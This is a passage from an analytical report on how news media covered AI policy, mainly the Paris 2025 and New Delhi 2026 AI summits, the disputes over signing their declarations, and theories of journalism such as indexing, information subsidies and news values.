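The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, pointed out that the American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign the declaration. Many reporters used Vance's speech to explain the refusal. Hallam asked "Why did the US decline to sign?" and answered with Vance's remarks on regulation and censorship, and Bhaumik reported that the United States refused "arguing that excessive regulations could stifle the growth" of AI. But Vance never mentioned the declaration in his speech, and the declaration doesn't call for regulation. The Standard's summary, that the signatories wanted "regulation" to make AI open and ethical, made the refusal seem to follow naturally from the speech.

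Heise gave a better explanation, citing Politico's report that the Americans objected to wording about inclusive and sustainable AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* also reported objections to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity and diversity. These accounts fit Trump's opposition to diversity programmes and the text itself, which has "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title and mentions gender equality. However, they rest on unnamed sources, and RUSI called the explanation widespread speculation.

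Britain gave its reasons over several hours. Early on, a representative of Prime Minister Keir Starmer told The Guardian only that Britain signs what is in its "national interests", according to eWeek. In a fuller statement later, the government said it agreed with much of the declaration but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The Guardian changed its story 11 times, so readers of an early version, or of a paper that reprinted one, may have missed this explanation.

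The explanation is accurate as criticism of the text. On governance, the signatories mostly took note of work elsewhere and looked forward to more meetings, and they didn't mention national security. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes a note, missing from the Canadian copy, that the declaration covers only civil uses of AI. This supports the complaint about security but also weakens it, because according to the same note the two earlier summits took this approach, and Britain hosted one and co-hosted the other. British ministers may have wanted more on AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons, which Bletchley had covered without discussing military uses.

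The rival explanation is that Britain followed Washington. An unnamed Labour MP told The Guardian that the country had "little strategic room but to be downstream of the US". heise relayed reports that the British government saw no point in a declaration without the leading AI nation and did not want to oppose the United States. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the philosopher John Tasioulas saw the refusal as reflecting both alignment with the United States and an older British preference for less cautious regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

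Downing Street denied it. Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", and told the BBC that "this isn't about the US". Another commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, suggested that the refusal might even be a defence of the Bletchley approach, since Britain was still funding AI security research.

The evidence doesn't settle Britain's motive. Its stated objection was true, but governments often sign vague declarations, which commit them to little. The objection alone therefore doesn't explain why Britain refused when France, Germany, Japan and Canada signed. Relations with Washington would explain it, but the evidence for that is an anonymous MP, second-hand reports and inference from the timing. Both motives could have played a part. Reporters would need better sources to say that Britain refused because the United States did, though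 they could fairly write that it joined the United States in refusing.

The Law Gazette and CSIS noted that the British and American objections were nearly opposite. Britain wanted more in the declaration about security and governance, while the United States reportedly wanted less about inclusion and international cooperation. Many headlines began "US and UK refuse", which was correct but implied that the two governments objected for the same reason.

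### What the signatures displaced

CSIS wrote that the news from Paris "was dominated by those who did not sign". Nobody seems to have tested this by systematically counting the coverage. Ground News, a news aggregator, grouped 94 articles about the refusals on its page *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, but there is no matching figure for coverage of the rest of the summit.

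The four full reports largely left out investment. France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in AI over several years, according to CSIS, but none of the four gave the figure. heise came closest to covering investment by mentioning the EU's plans for AI "gigafactories". An eWeek round-up listed investment among four outcomes of the summit, along with new open-source tools to protect children online, but put the refusals first.

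The four also left out the first full International AI Safety Report, the survey of scientific evidence that Britain had commissioned from Bengio at Bletchley. It appeared on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit. The signatories didn't mention it in their declaration either, although they endorsed plans for a separate scientific panel at the United Nations. In the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that both the safety report and discussion of AI risks had been sidelined, but its headline was about the countries that had signed.

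Researchers who work on AI safety had a complaint that fitted neither side of the dispute over regulation. RUSI wrote that they had come to Paris expecting a change of priorities, but also some respect for the process begun at Bletchley. On this view, the declaration was too weak on danger, while Vance implied in his speech that people worried too much about it. The BBC and The Guardian instead quoted Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, who said that Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI by not signing. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) lists both outlets among those that used the charity's statement. The declaration had three sentences on safety, and neither outlet asked Dudfield how it would have made AI safer. Listeners to American public radio did hear that the summits were becoming "less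 and less about safety" (Shivaram, 2025).

France had a case for changing the summit's focus. According to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), Macron and his AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, opened the summit by stressing inclusivity and consensus. The agenda gave high priority to jobs, energy and unequal access, which partly answered the open letter against Bletchley. Macron argued that people will reject AI if they don't trust it, so rules can help the technology spread. France also had a commercial interest, since the organisers hoped the summit would attract investment to Europe, according to the Dayton Daily News.

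That case justifies adding subjects, but not dropping one. The Bletchley Declaration had covered both catastrophic harm and bias in a short text, so the French organisers had a model for covering both. Paris still included safety research, and RUSI's second commentary reported progress at side events on how to manage AI risks. But few political reporters would have gone to those events while Vance was speaking at the Grand Palais.

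In one of the less noticed parts of the declaration, the signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* mentioned it in the second paragraph. The commitment has outlasted the dispute. In 2026, Brookings reported that the UN forum was advancing and would hold its second session in New York in May 2027. The Paris summit was not solely responsible, because the UN General Assembly had already adopted the plan.

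## New Delhi 2026: investment, disorder and the gap between home and foreign coverage

India hosted the fourth AI summit, which Prime Minister Modi's government called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first held in a developing country, and its main subject was how countries without major AI companies could obtain the technology and use it for development. The Bletchley Park summit had about 150 participants. More than 250,000 people registered for the New Delhi summit, which included a public exhibition, according to Jett and Perlo (2026) in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, a report for NBC News.

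Some reporters described the New Delhi summit as India's arrival as an AI power, while others concentrated on queues, closed roads and a robot dog that its exhibitors had misrepresented. People who had followed the earlier summits asked what had happened to the focus on safety.

### What the summit produced

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has seven short sections on subjects such as access to AI, science, skills and energy use. In it, governments mostly "take note of" voluntary projects, including a charter on access and an online collection of successful uses of AI. They promise no money, computing power or rules. The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" is three sentences long, as is the Paris declaration's paragraph on safety, but the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi text.

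Negotiators had settled the wording early. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final version. The list of signatories was still open, and the Indian government held the text back for a day to collect more names, according to the AFP report in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

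As in Paris, reports differed on the number of signatories. State radio gave 88 "countries and international organisations" in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave the figure as 88 countries, although the minister quoted in the article had counted 86 countries and two organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to a ministry statement in Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The total is then 91, made up of 89 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. The embassy's list has only 89 entries because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

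Thirteen companies also made voluntary commitments, according to Tech Policy Press' *India’s AI Ecosystem*. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) described these under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". They included no limits on dangerous models, which a reader who remembered the promises in Seoul would expect. The heading is accurate only if safety is defined broadly. Amlan Mohanty, a Carnegie India fellow who advises the Indian government, gave Jett and Perlo such a definition, saying that safety now included having enough data on jobs to make good policy.

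The investment figures need careful reading because they cover different periods. The "$200 billion boost" in Nolan's headline followed a forecast by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, that India would receive more than that within two years. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) reported pledges of over $250 billion for infrastructure alone. The two largest were from the Indian conglomerates Reliance, which promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, which promised $100 billion by 2035. If both spread their spending evenly, only about $50 billion would fall within Vaishnaw's two years, so most of his total would have to come from elsewhere. Jett and Perlo usefully compared the combined $210 billion with the more than $630 billion that American technology giants expected to spend in 2026, but they didn't mention that the Indian money would take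 seven years or more to arrive, which makes the gap much wider.

### Words that are not in the declaration

The table applies the reading questions to five full reports. Three are the AFP, Fortune and NBC stories. The other two are Krishnan's *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (2026), for the German broadcaster DW, and a Bloomberg report that the Pakistani newspaper The News reprinted as *Modi’s chaotic AI summit showed India’s clout and constraints* (2026).

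| Report | Subject of headline | First person quoted | Declaration, as reported | Claim checked | Winner or loser named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Malaysia Today (AFP) | The summit | Michael Kratsios, White House | Non-binding; security, skills, energy use, a "cautious tone" on risks | None | The AI industry gains, according to a critic |
| Nolan (Fortune) | The summit | Mark Surman, Mozilla | Non-binding; access, health care, education, safeguards, transparency | None | India "largely succeeded" on investment |
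| Krishnan (DW) | India's governance push | Modi | Not yet published | India's stress on responsible AI, against its own laws | None |
| Jett and Perlo (NBC) | The summit | Jakob Mökander, Tony Blair Institute | Not yet published | Size of pledges, against American spending | "Some wins for India" |
| The News (Bloomberg) | Modi's summit | Reema Bhattacharya, risk analyst | Not yet published | India's ambitions, against the cost of leading models | India got what it wanted, according to Bhattacharya |

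Three of the five appeared on Friday 20 February, a day before the declaration. The Indian government had delayed the text to gain signatures, so several foreign correspondents summed up the week without it and wrote about the pledges and the disorder instead.

The two reports that described the declaration both said it was non-binding, which none of the four full reports from Paris had done. But both also attributed to it content it doesn't have. Nolan wrote that its aims included expanding AI's role in health care and ensuring "ethical safeguards and transparency". The text mentions none of these. She also called its principles "human-centric", a term that isn't in the text but was prominent in Vaishnaw's briefing. According to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, he announced there that the world had accepted Modi's "human-centric AI vision". AFP wrote that the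 declaration struck a cautious tone on risks "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens. As evidence, AFP cited a sentence about understanding "potential security aspects", but the declaration names no particular danger.

The Independent's *Can India become the third pole in global AI dominance?* (2026) wrongly reported that the declaration "commits signatories" to the "democratic diffusion" of AI. The signatories only took note of a voluntary charter with that phrase in its name.

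Indian reports based on the official press release covered the declaration's content better. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) accurately listed all seven sections. But the release also praised the declaration as "a significant milestone in global cooperation". The same phrase appeared on state radio, in the Nagaland newspaper Eastern Mirror, in India's north-east, and in the Hindu nationalist weekly Organiser's *New Delhi Declaration adopted by 88 countries* (2026).

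### America rejects global governance, then signs

On the Friday, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." SpaceDaily carried AFP's first report, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), which put "totally" in the headline and contrasted the remark with a speech by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Common Dreams, a left-wing American site, inferred in *US Opposes AI Rules* that the United States "apparently" would not endorse the declaration. That was a fair guess, since the United States had declined to sign the Paris declaration, but it signed this one the next day.

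The American rejection of global governance and the American signature on the declaration are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested. The declaration creates no global governance, and its signatories promise to respect "national sovereignty" and praise "industry-led voluntary measures", both of which suit the position Kratsios set out. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". AFP's second report was the most informative on this point because it included the rejection, the signature and Kak's explanation.

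Most coverage left out Kratsios's support for policies that safeguard the public interest. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he called them "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". He wanted each country to make its own, preferably sector by sector, and he attacked policies focused on "safety and speculative risks". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reported both his rejection of global governance and his support for safeguards at home.

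Kratsios also announced loans, a World Bank fund and a corps of technical volunteers to help poorer countries adopt American chips, models and software. The Indian news agency IANS mentioned the offer in its headline, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). For a summit about access, the offer was arguably bigger news than the rejection because, unlike the declaration, it came with public money.

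### The robot dog

On Tuesday 17 February, a professor from Galgotias University, a private institution near Delhi, told the state broadcaster DD News that the university had developed a robot dog called Orion. Internet users soon recognised it as a Unitree Go2, a Chinese product that sells from $1,600. The next day officials ordered the university to take down its stand, according to an AP report in Fortune, *India’s AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* (2026).

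The most useful account of the episode, Newslaundry's *From Orion to TJ* (2026), from an Indian site that covers the media, traced how journalists helped the claim spread. The DD reporter praised the "cute little robot" without asking where it came from, and the news agency PTI ran a press release that called it a crowd puller. The same model then appeared as "TJ" with the technology company Wipro, and a PTI caption and reports on two other channels didn't mention its Chinese maker. An online search could have shown who made the robot. Alt News' *Galgotias fiasco* (2026), from a fact-checking site, recorded that Vaishnaw had also shared the footage, praising "Bharat's sovereign models" (Bharat is another name for India), before deleting his post.

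The university later denied ever claiming to have built the robot, but by then the story had become political. The opposition Congress party said Modi's government had made India a "laughing stock", and one of its spokesmen called the summit a "cheap China Bazaar", according to The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit turns political flashpoint as Congress targets Centre*.

One can learn little about a country's AI research from a toy-like robot at an exhibition. How the organisers allotted the space is a better story. *Scaling the summit* (2026), in Shaastra, the magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, reports that Galgotias had a larger stand than four of the elite IITs and a research institute combined.

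### Was the divide between home and abroad?

The website ThePrint regularly summarises foreign coverage of India, and its digests helped create the impression that outsiders had sneered at the summit. The clearest example is *Global media sums up India’s AI summit as a mix of ambition* (2026), whose headline also includes the phrase "fallen short" and mentions an "out-of-control" VIP culture. For the summit itself, the digest cited only two publications, both British. The Economist described roads closed to everyone but VIPs and visitors walking more than a mile to find a taxi. The Financial Times wrote that India's ambitions had "hit limits".

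Days earlier, ThePrint's *Optimism, with caution* (2026) had drawn on a favourable Economist article about India's boom in data centres. The choice of article therefore did much to set the tone. In a separate ThePrint column, *Foreign media isn't convinced of India's AI dreams. Patronising headlines tell all* (2026), Shailaja Bajpai judged recent foreign coverage of India "mostly encouraging" and objected mainly to the headlines, though her column's own headline does not make that distinction.

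One of the headlines she disliked was on a Bloomberg opinion column by Cathy Thorbecke, reprinted as ThePrint's *India can sell its vision, but it can’t spectacle its way* (2026). Thorbecke wrote of "dysfunction", but she also found the public's enthusiasm real and quoted students who took the crowds as a sign of how much people cared. She pointed out that India's widely cited high totals for AI use partly reflect its population of 1.4 billion. Bloomberg's news report called the summit "chaotic" in its headline but described the guest list as a forceful demonstration of India's influence.

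Admirers of the summit relied on an even smaller sample. IANS's *India AI Impact Summit recognised as landmark event for Global South* (2026) based its account of how "the foreign media" saw the event on one opinion article from South Africa. Mishra (2026) noted in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* that Modi later claimed "the entire world wholeheartedly praised India's potential" at the summit.

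Much of the harshest criticism was Indian:

| Indian outlet | Political leaning or type | How it treated the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Hindu nationalist | Milestone in global cooperation |
| Republic World (2026) | Sympathetic to the government | Showcase that "made headlines for controversy", then a guide to robot dogs |
| BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* | Fact-checking site | Investment announcements instead of welfare for all |
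| National Herald's *Is India ready for AI?* | Linked to Congress | Lack of transparency about who will govern AI |
| People's Democracy (2026) | Communist party weekly | Appearance of technological prowess in place of the reality |

Bajpai agreed with The Economist about VIP culture, as did a Newslaundry column, *Media can’t kill India’s colonial mindset if it bows before VIPs* (2026). Vaishnaw himself apologised for the first day's chaos, according to Thorbecke. These examples suggest that an outlet's attitude to Modi's government, and how far it relied on official releases, shaped its coverage more than its nationality did. They are too few to show which view most Indians read, especially as nearly all are in English.

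The ruling party tried to portray criticism as disloyalty. After young Congress members held a shirtless protest inside the exhibition, a party spokesman accused the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi of planning it to damage India's image. *BJP accuses Congress leader Rahul Gandhi of orchestrating actions* (2026), from state radio's News On AIR, reported the accusation in full and included no reply.

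### What happened to safety

The Economist wrote that the summits had turned from an earnest discussion of risks into "something like a giant trade show", as quoted in ThePrint's *‘Global summit-turned-hype show’ to ‘unignorable market’* (2026). The AI Now Institute had made a similar complaint in *Reframing Impact* (2026). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and other dangers more urgently than ever, but only "in the corridors".

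The declaration's text supports these critics' view. But to correct the "narrative" that India left frontier risks behind, the Carnegie Endowment has published a conversation with Balaraman Ravindran, who was involved in the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. The New Delhi summit did include safety work, such as a shared collection of testing tools that the declaration mentions. A summit can host discussions of safety and still leave the subject out of the text that ministers sign, and a report based only on that text would miss those discussions.

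Disorder could also push safety out of the news. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*, a Fortune story that Nolan (2026) published shortly before her article on the declaration, opened with Yoshua Bengio stuck in traffic on his way to an event about the International AI Safety Report. It then covered missing speakers, stolen devices and two rival chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who would not hold hands on stage, but it mentioned none of the safety report's findings.

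### The wrong yardstick, or a spectacle?

India's defenders have a reasonable complaint about foreign coverage. The hosts set out to discuss access and development, so reporters who ask only about catastrophic risk, or about whether India can build models to rival America's, are judging the summit by Bletchley's agenda or by a goal that Indian officials said they were not pursuing. "We are not trying to burn millions of GPUs building artificial general intelligence," Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's AI programme, told The Economist. According to the South African article that IANS cited, the summit mattered because people in rich countries use AI at roughly twice the rate of those in the Global South, the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, also saw a turn towards a less Western-centred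 agenda.

Indian officials also invited the comparison with the leaders, which weakens the complaint. Vaishnaw cited a Stanford ranking that put India third in the world for AI "vibrancy", and he praised the country's "sovereign models".

The lawyer Apar Gupta, who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation and is the summit's best-known Indian critic, judged the event by its promise to democratise AI. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), he counted 793 public events and found that government bodies had helped to organise about 40 percent, and multinational companies and industry groups another 35 percent. Chief executives had a round table, while workers and human rights groups had no forum of similar rank. He also described officials evicting homeless people from the road to the venue.

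Gupta published this on 15 February, the day before the summit opened, so it is a forecast based on the programme. His figures leave about 200 events for everyone else, far more than any earlier summit offered, and attendees told Jett and Perlo that this summit was open to many more people. But being able to walk around an exhibition is a limited form of access. Alanoca and Okolo report criticism that the organisers physically excluded civil society, and on the opening day guards cleared exhibitors from their stands for Modi's visit. Reports of the closures were therefore relevant to the summit's stated purpose, though few writers made the connection.

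Gupta's argument also doesn't fit the supposed divide between home and foreign opinion. He wrote it for an American website, the Indian site The Wire republished it as *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), and DW quoted him calling the event "political theater". Krishnan's DW report was the best of the five at judging the summit by its own aims. He quoted mostly Indian experts, described the discussions of affordable AI for health and education, and asked how India enforces responsible use at home, where the main law on AI dates from 2000.

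Hardly any of the news reports asked whether the access projects would work. In April the Carnegie Endowment asked this about the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI, and considered whether it might become another well-meant international scheme that few people use.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Early coverage is thin and again depends heavily on the host. According to the headline of an article listed on ThePrint's AI summit page, Geneva will hold the event "to protect fundamental rights". The article cites Swiss officials who want to align technology with a rules-based international order. The New Delhi declaration, which Switzerland endorsed, doesn't mention rights. The researchers Alanoca and Okolo write that advocates want the Geneva summit to bring a "course correction" that gives more weight to people outside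 government and industry.

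## Why policy stories become contests, and whether that is a fault

From Sacramento to New Delhi, reporters often covered AI policy as a story about who had won, who had refused to sign and who looked foolish. They worked for wire agencies, broadcasters and trade sites in many countries, so the habits of a few individuals can't be the whole explanation. Research on journalism suggests three broader explanations: reporters follow disagreements among officials, rely on material that interested parties prepare for them, and prefer events with a conflict, a deadline or a famous name. All three can shape a single article, but each predicts a different pattern of coverage.

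### Following the officials

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the news to official debate. In his account, they include roughly the range of views that mainstream officials express, and include outsiders' views mainly when an official is already making the same argument. The rule is convenient because reporters can defend it to an editor or an angry reader as fairness to elected representatives.

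Bennett tested the idea on the New York Times's coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, between January 1983 and October 1986. Two coders, working mainly from the newspaper's published index, found 1,177 opinions on the policy, 889 of them in news stories. Of those 889, 604 came from American officials and government bodies and 139 from domestic sources outside government, including interest groups and opinion polls.

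The timing of the changes is more informative than the totals. For three years, a majority in the House of Representatives resisted President Reagan's requests for military aid. In spring 1986 the White House campaigned against vulnerable members, and in June the House approved the aid. Congressional opposition fell from 19 percent of reported opinion to 5 percent, and opposition on the newspaper's opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range. The public remained opposed, with opposition in Harris polls averaging almost 60 percent over the period.

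One weakness in the design is that Bennett measured opposition in Congress by how much of it the Times reported, so his correlation (0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure) is between two parts of the same newspaper. If members of Congress kept objecting but the Times stopped reporting it, his figures would look the same as if the objections had stopped.

If indexing explains coverage of AI laws, the range of opinion in the news should narrow once officials reach a deal, even if outside critics still object. Coverage of California's bills fits this fairly well. In 2024 prominent Democrats disagreed in public about SB 1047, and reporters printed rival views at length. A year later Newsom and Wiener agreed on SB 53, and none of the eight reports of the signing mentioned that legislators had removed the compulsory audits. But the companies had also become quieter by then, so the officials' agreement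 may not be what narrowed the coverage. At Bletchley Park, critics outside the summit got wide coverage for their complaint about present harms in the same week that the American vice-president made that complaint.

Other cases fit less well. The five reports of the SB 1047 vote quoted none of the 16 Assembly members who opposed the bill and drew much of the case against it from companies and investors. After more than 80 governments had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, AFP still quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who did not represent a government.

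Bennett was describing the United States, and he expected indexing to work most consistently on military, foreign, trade and economic policy. *Unamerican Views* (Sabry, 2017) argues that the hypothesis has limits elsewhere. One reason, as the EU shows, is that reporters may have several sets of officials to follow. In the November 2023 dispute over AI models, Reuters quoted only the German government, while Euractiv and Brussels Signal quoted only people from the European Parliament. Their coverage disagreed even though all three followed official opinion.

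### Ready-made material

An information subsidy is material, such as a press release, briefing or finished quotation, that lowers the cost of reporting. The supplier does part of the reporter's work and gets a better chance of seeing its version in print. The idea comes from the American communication scholar Oscar Gandy (1982). His book *Beyond agenda setting: Information subsidies and public policy* examines how corporations, officials, politicians and consumer advocates use the media to influence policy, and how unequal their ability to do so is.

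Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *Four Rumours and an Explanation*, measured how much British newspapers relied on outside material. They examined 2,207 domestic news stories from two weeks in the mid-2000s in the Guardian, Times, Independent, Telegraph and Daily Mail. Public relations material supplied all or most of the content in 19 percent of the stories, and news agencies or other media did so in 49 percent. One Times report, under a journalist's name, reproduced a Ministry of Defence press release almost exactly. Business supplied 38 percent of the public relations material the newspapers used, government and politicians 21 percent, and charities and other non-governmental groups 11 percent.

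Lewis and his colleagues attribute this to workload. Editorial staff stayed at about 500 per newspaper company through the 1990s while the number of pages grew, and journalists later had to write for websites as well. The health editor of The Times told them that reporters were "churning" stories, not writing them.

*Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News*, an American study that followed one Indianapolis station for four weeks in 1987, found more resistance. Producers and editors kept fewer than a quarter of the news releases and other supplied items at the first sorting, and they kept material from business and government least often. The two results are compatible, because a newsroom can discard three releases in four and still fill a fifth of its stories from the rest. Business may also send so much material that it ends up with the largest share despite a low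 success rate.

If information subsidies (material that interested parties supply to reporters) explain the coverage, outlets with no reason to coordinate should use the same wording and repeat the handout's omissions. Both happen in coverage of AI laws and summits. Four outlets printed Wiener's line about innovation and safety going "hand in hand", and several Indian outlets called the New Delhi declaration "a significant milestone in global cooperation". Reporting based on facts that no party had supplied would be evidence against the explanation. The San Francisco Public Press did this kind of reporting when it compared New York's amended law with California's and found a match of about 95 percent.

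A policy story can become a contest of quotations only if opposing sides both supply reporters with material. When one government supplies it all, as in New Delhi, the coverage is likely to be favorable. For SB 1047, a senator's press office supplied one side and investors and trade groups supplied the other, so a reporter could write a balanced story without reading the bill.

Campaigners also send such material to people outside newspapers. In *Toward a Political Economy of Framing*, Gandy (2016) looked back on his idea and observed that researchers had applied it mostly to the media and to persuading individuals, and much less to legislatures, regulators and courts. A trade group's letter to a state senator can change a clause in a bill without any reporter seeing the letter.

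### Who is heard in AI news

If ready-made material shapes coverage, organisations with large press offices should be prominent in AI news. *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen's 2018 study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, found this pattern in eight months of coverage by six British outlets. Most articles were framed around industry concerns, and industry supplied more sources than any other group. The outlets often amplified companies' self-interested claims and treated AI as a private commercial matter, which left little room for public action. The study is now a historical baseline, because few governments were then writing AI laws for reporters to cover.

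Zai and colleagues' count is later and more detailed, but it also ends before ChatGPT's release. They studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022. Of 2,594 articles, 1,588 contained at least one interpretation of AI. Eleven people coded 6,841 interpretations and recorded who made each one. A second analysis used software that identifies named people and organisations.

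| Whose voice | Share in manual coding | Share in automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Other experts | 6.3% | Almost none |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The manual figures are the better guide to who was speaking. The software missed most of the journalists' interpretations, because journalists rarely name themselves in their own articles, and it overcounted politicians by including those who were named without speaking. The study reports that the difference between the two sets of shares is not statistically significant, but the test value it gives (56.2, with seven degrees of freedom) would be highly significant.

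Excluding journalists, business supplied 36 percent of the interpretations, scientists 31 percent and politicians 9 percent. Business speakers were mostly favourable to AI, and people from civil society were the most critical. Only about 4 percent of all interpretations, including those by journalists, used the frame closest to this report's subject, which calls for regulation or other public measures.

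So neither study shows whom reporters quote in stories about AI laws. The readings in earlier chapters suggest that politicians become more prominent once there is a bill to vote on or sign, since all eight reports of SB 53's signing quoted Newsom or Wiener first. That fits indexing better than it fits an industry-led debate, although the first quotation is a crude measure and the reports often quoted companies soon after.

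An outlet's politics may also affect which dispute its readers hear about. Brennen and Nielsen found that right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. Allaham and colleagues found that in American articles from 2022 to 2024, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm.

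### Conflict, deadlines and famous people

News values are the qualities that make editors treat one event as more newsworthy than another, such as conflict, a deadline or a well-known person. A bill has far more of these qualities on the day of a vote than while a committee is amending it.

President Obama's health reform is a good example because researchers tracked its coverage by month. Pew Research Center's *Six Things to Know About Health Care Coverage* examined 5,557 American news stories from June 2009 to March 2010. Health care had taken up less than 1 percent of the news in 2007 and 2008, though it made up about a sixth of the economy. Its share reached 21 percent in August 2009, when citizens shouted at politicians in public meetings, and 27 percent in March 2010, when Congress passed the law, then fell to 3 percent in April. Obama was a leading figure in 22 percent of the stories,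 and nobody else was a leading figure in more than 2 percent. In September 2009 the second most prominent person was Joe Wilson, a congressman who had heckled Obama.

If this explanation is right, coverage of an AI law should jump at votes and vetoes, follow celebrities and drop when the law takes effect. Steady reporting of routine compliance would count against it. SB 1047 had Hollywood signatories, and routine compliance with SB 53 seems to have drawn little attention until OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Piper and Pearman found that, among the 15 industries that came up most often in North American AI stories, politics had the most negative coverage, while health care and finance had mostly positive coverage. This hints that politics makes AI news more negative, but their measure can't separate reporters' taste for conflict from the real conflicts in politics.

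The news-value explanation is also hard to test, because one can nearly always find some news value that fits an editor's choice afterwards. The Seoul summit had world leaders, famous companies and a fixed date, yet it seems to have drawn less coverage than Bletchley Park or Paris. The leaders' use of a video link may have made it less newsworthy, but a fair test would require predicting that effect in advance.

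### How reporters covered health reform

The health reform was another long, technical and divisive law, so it offers a rough baseline for AI policy. Pew divided news space and airtime among storylines:

| Storyline | All media | Newspapers | Talk shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and strategy | 40.8% | 35.7% | 48.0% |
| Description of plans | 22.7% | 21.2% | 20.3% |
| State of the health system | 9.1% | 18.3% | 3.7% |
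| Legislative process | 8.3% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Obama's own plan | 5.6% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Protests at public meetings | 3.7% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

Two years later, New Hampshire Public Radio's *How Opponents Won The Health Care Messaging War* (2012) reported that politics and strategy, together with the legislative process, had made up 49 percent of the coverage, against 23 percent for what the measure would do. Including coverage of Obama's own plan would raise the second figure to about 28 percent, but Pew noted that many stories describing the plans also discussed their political chances.

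Pew also searched about 65 news sources for phrases taken from the two sides' websites. The opponents' main terms, such as "government takeover", appeared about 18,000 times and the supporters' about 11,000 times, though the law still passed. The count doesn't distinguish reporters who repeated a phrase from those who refuted it, but it shows that talking points were common in coverage of complex laws well before SB 1047.

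By this standard, contest coverage of AI laws looks ordinary. Calling it unusual would require evidence that strategy took up clearly more than two-fifths of the space, and none of the AI studies described so far measured that share. The closest figures are lower. In the Spanish study of the EU AI Act, lobbying and controversies together made up about 10 percent of theme codings, though those categories are narrower than Pew's and the researchers counted passages rather than measuring space.

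The comparison has other limits. Pew's sample covered ten months and included talk shows, which devoted 31 percent of their airtime to the subject, while newspaper front pages gave it 10 percent of their space. The AI samples in earlier chapters are mostly written reports from the day of a decision, when a story has to describe the law at least briefly. Health reform also affected nearly every American directly, whereas general newspapers may not cover a law that applies to a handful of companies unless there is a fight over it.

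### Keeping score and explaining a clause

The main complaint about strategy coverage is that it hides what a law does. Readers could follow the campaign against Alex Bores in New York, including the millions spent on it, without learning what his bill would have required.

Covering the contest is defensible because lobbying, money and votes decide what becomes law. Someone who read only the final text of New York's RAISE Act would not know that the legislature had passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, or that the governor had it removed. They could not ask their representative about the ban, or judge the industry's later complaints about the law. Politics also explains much of SB 53, which Wiener wrote for a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. A newspaper that reported only the provisions would make each law look like the work of neutral experts.

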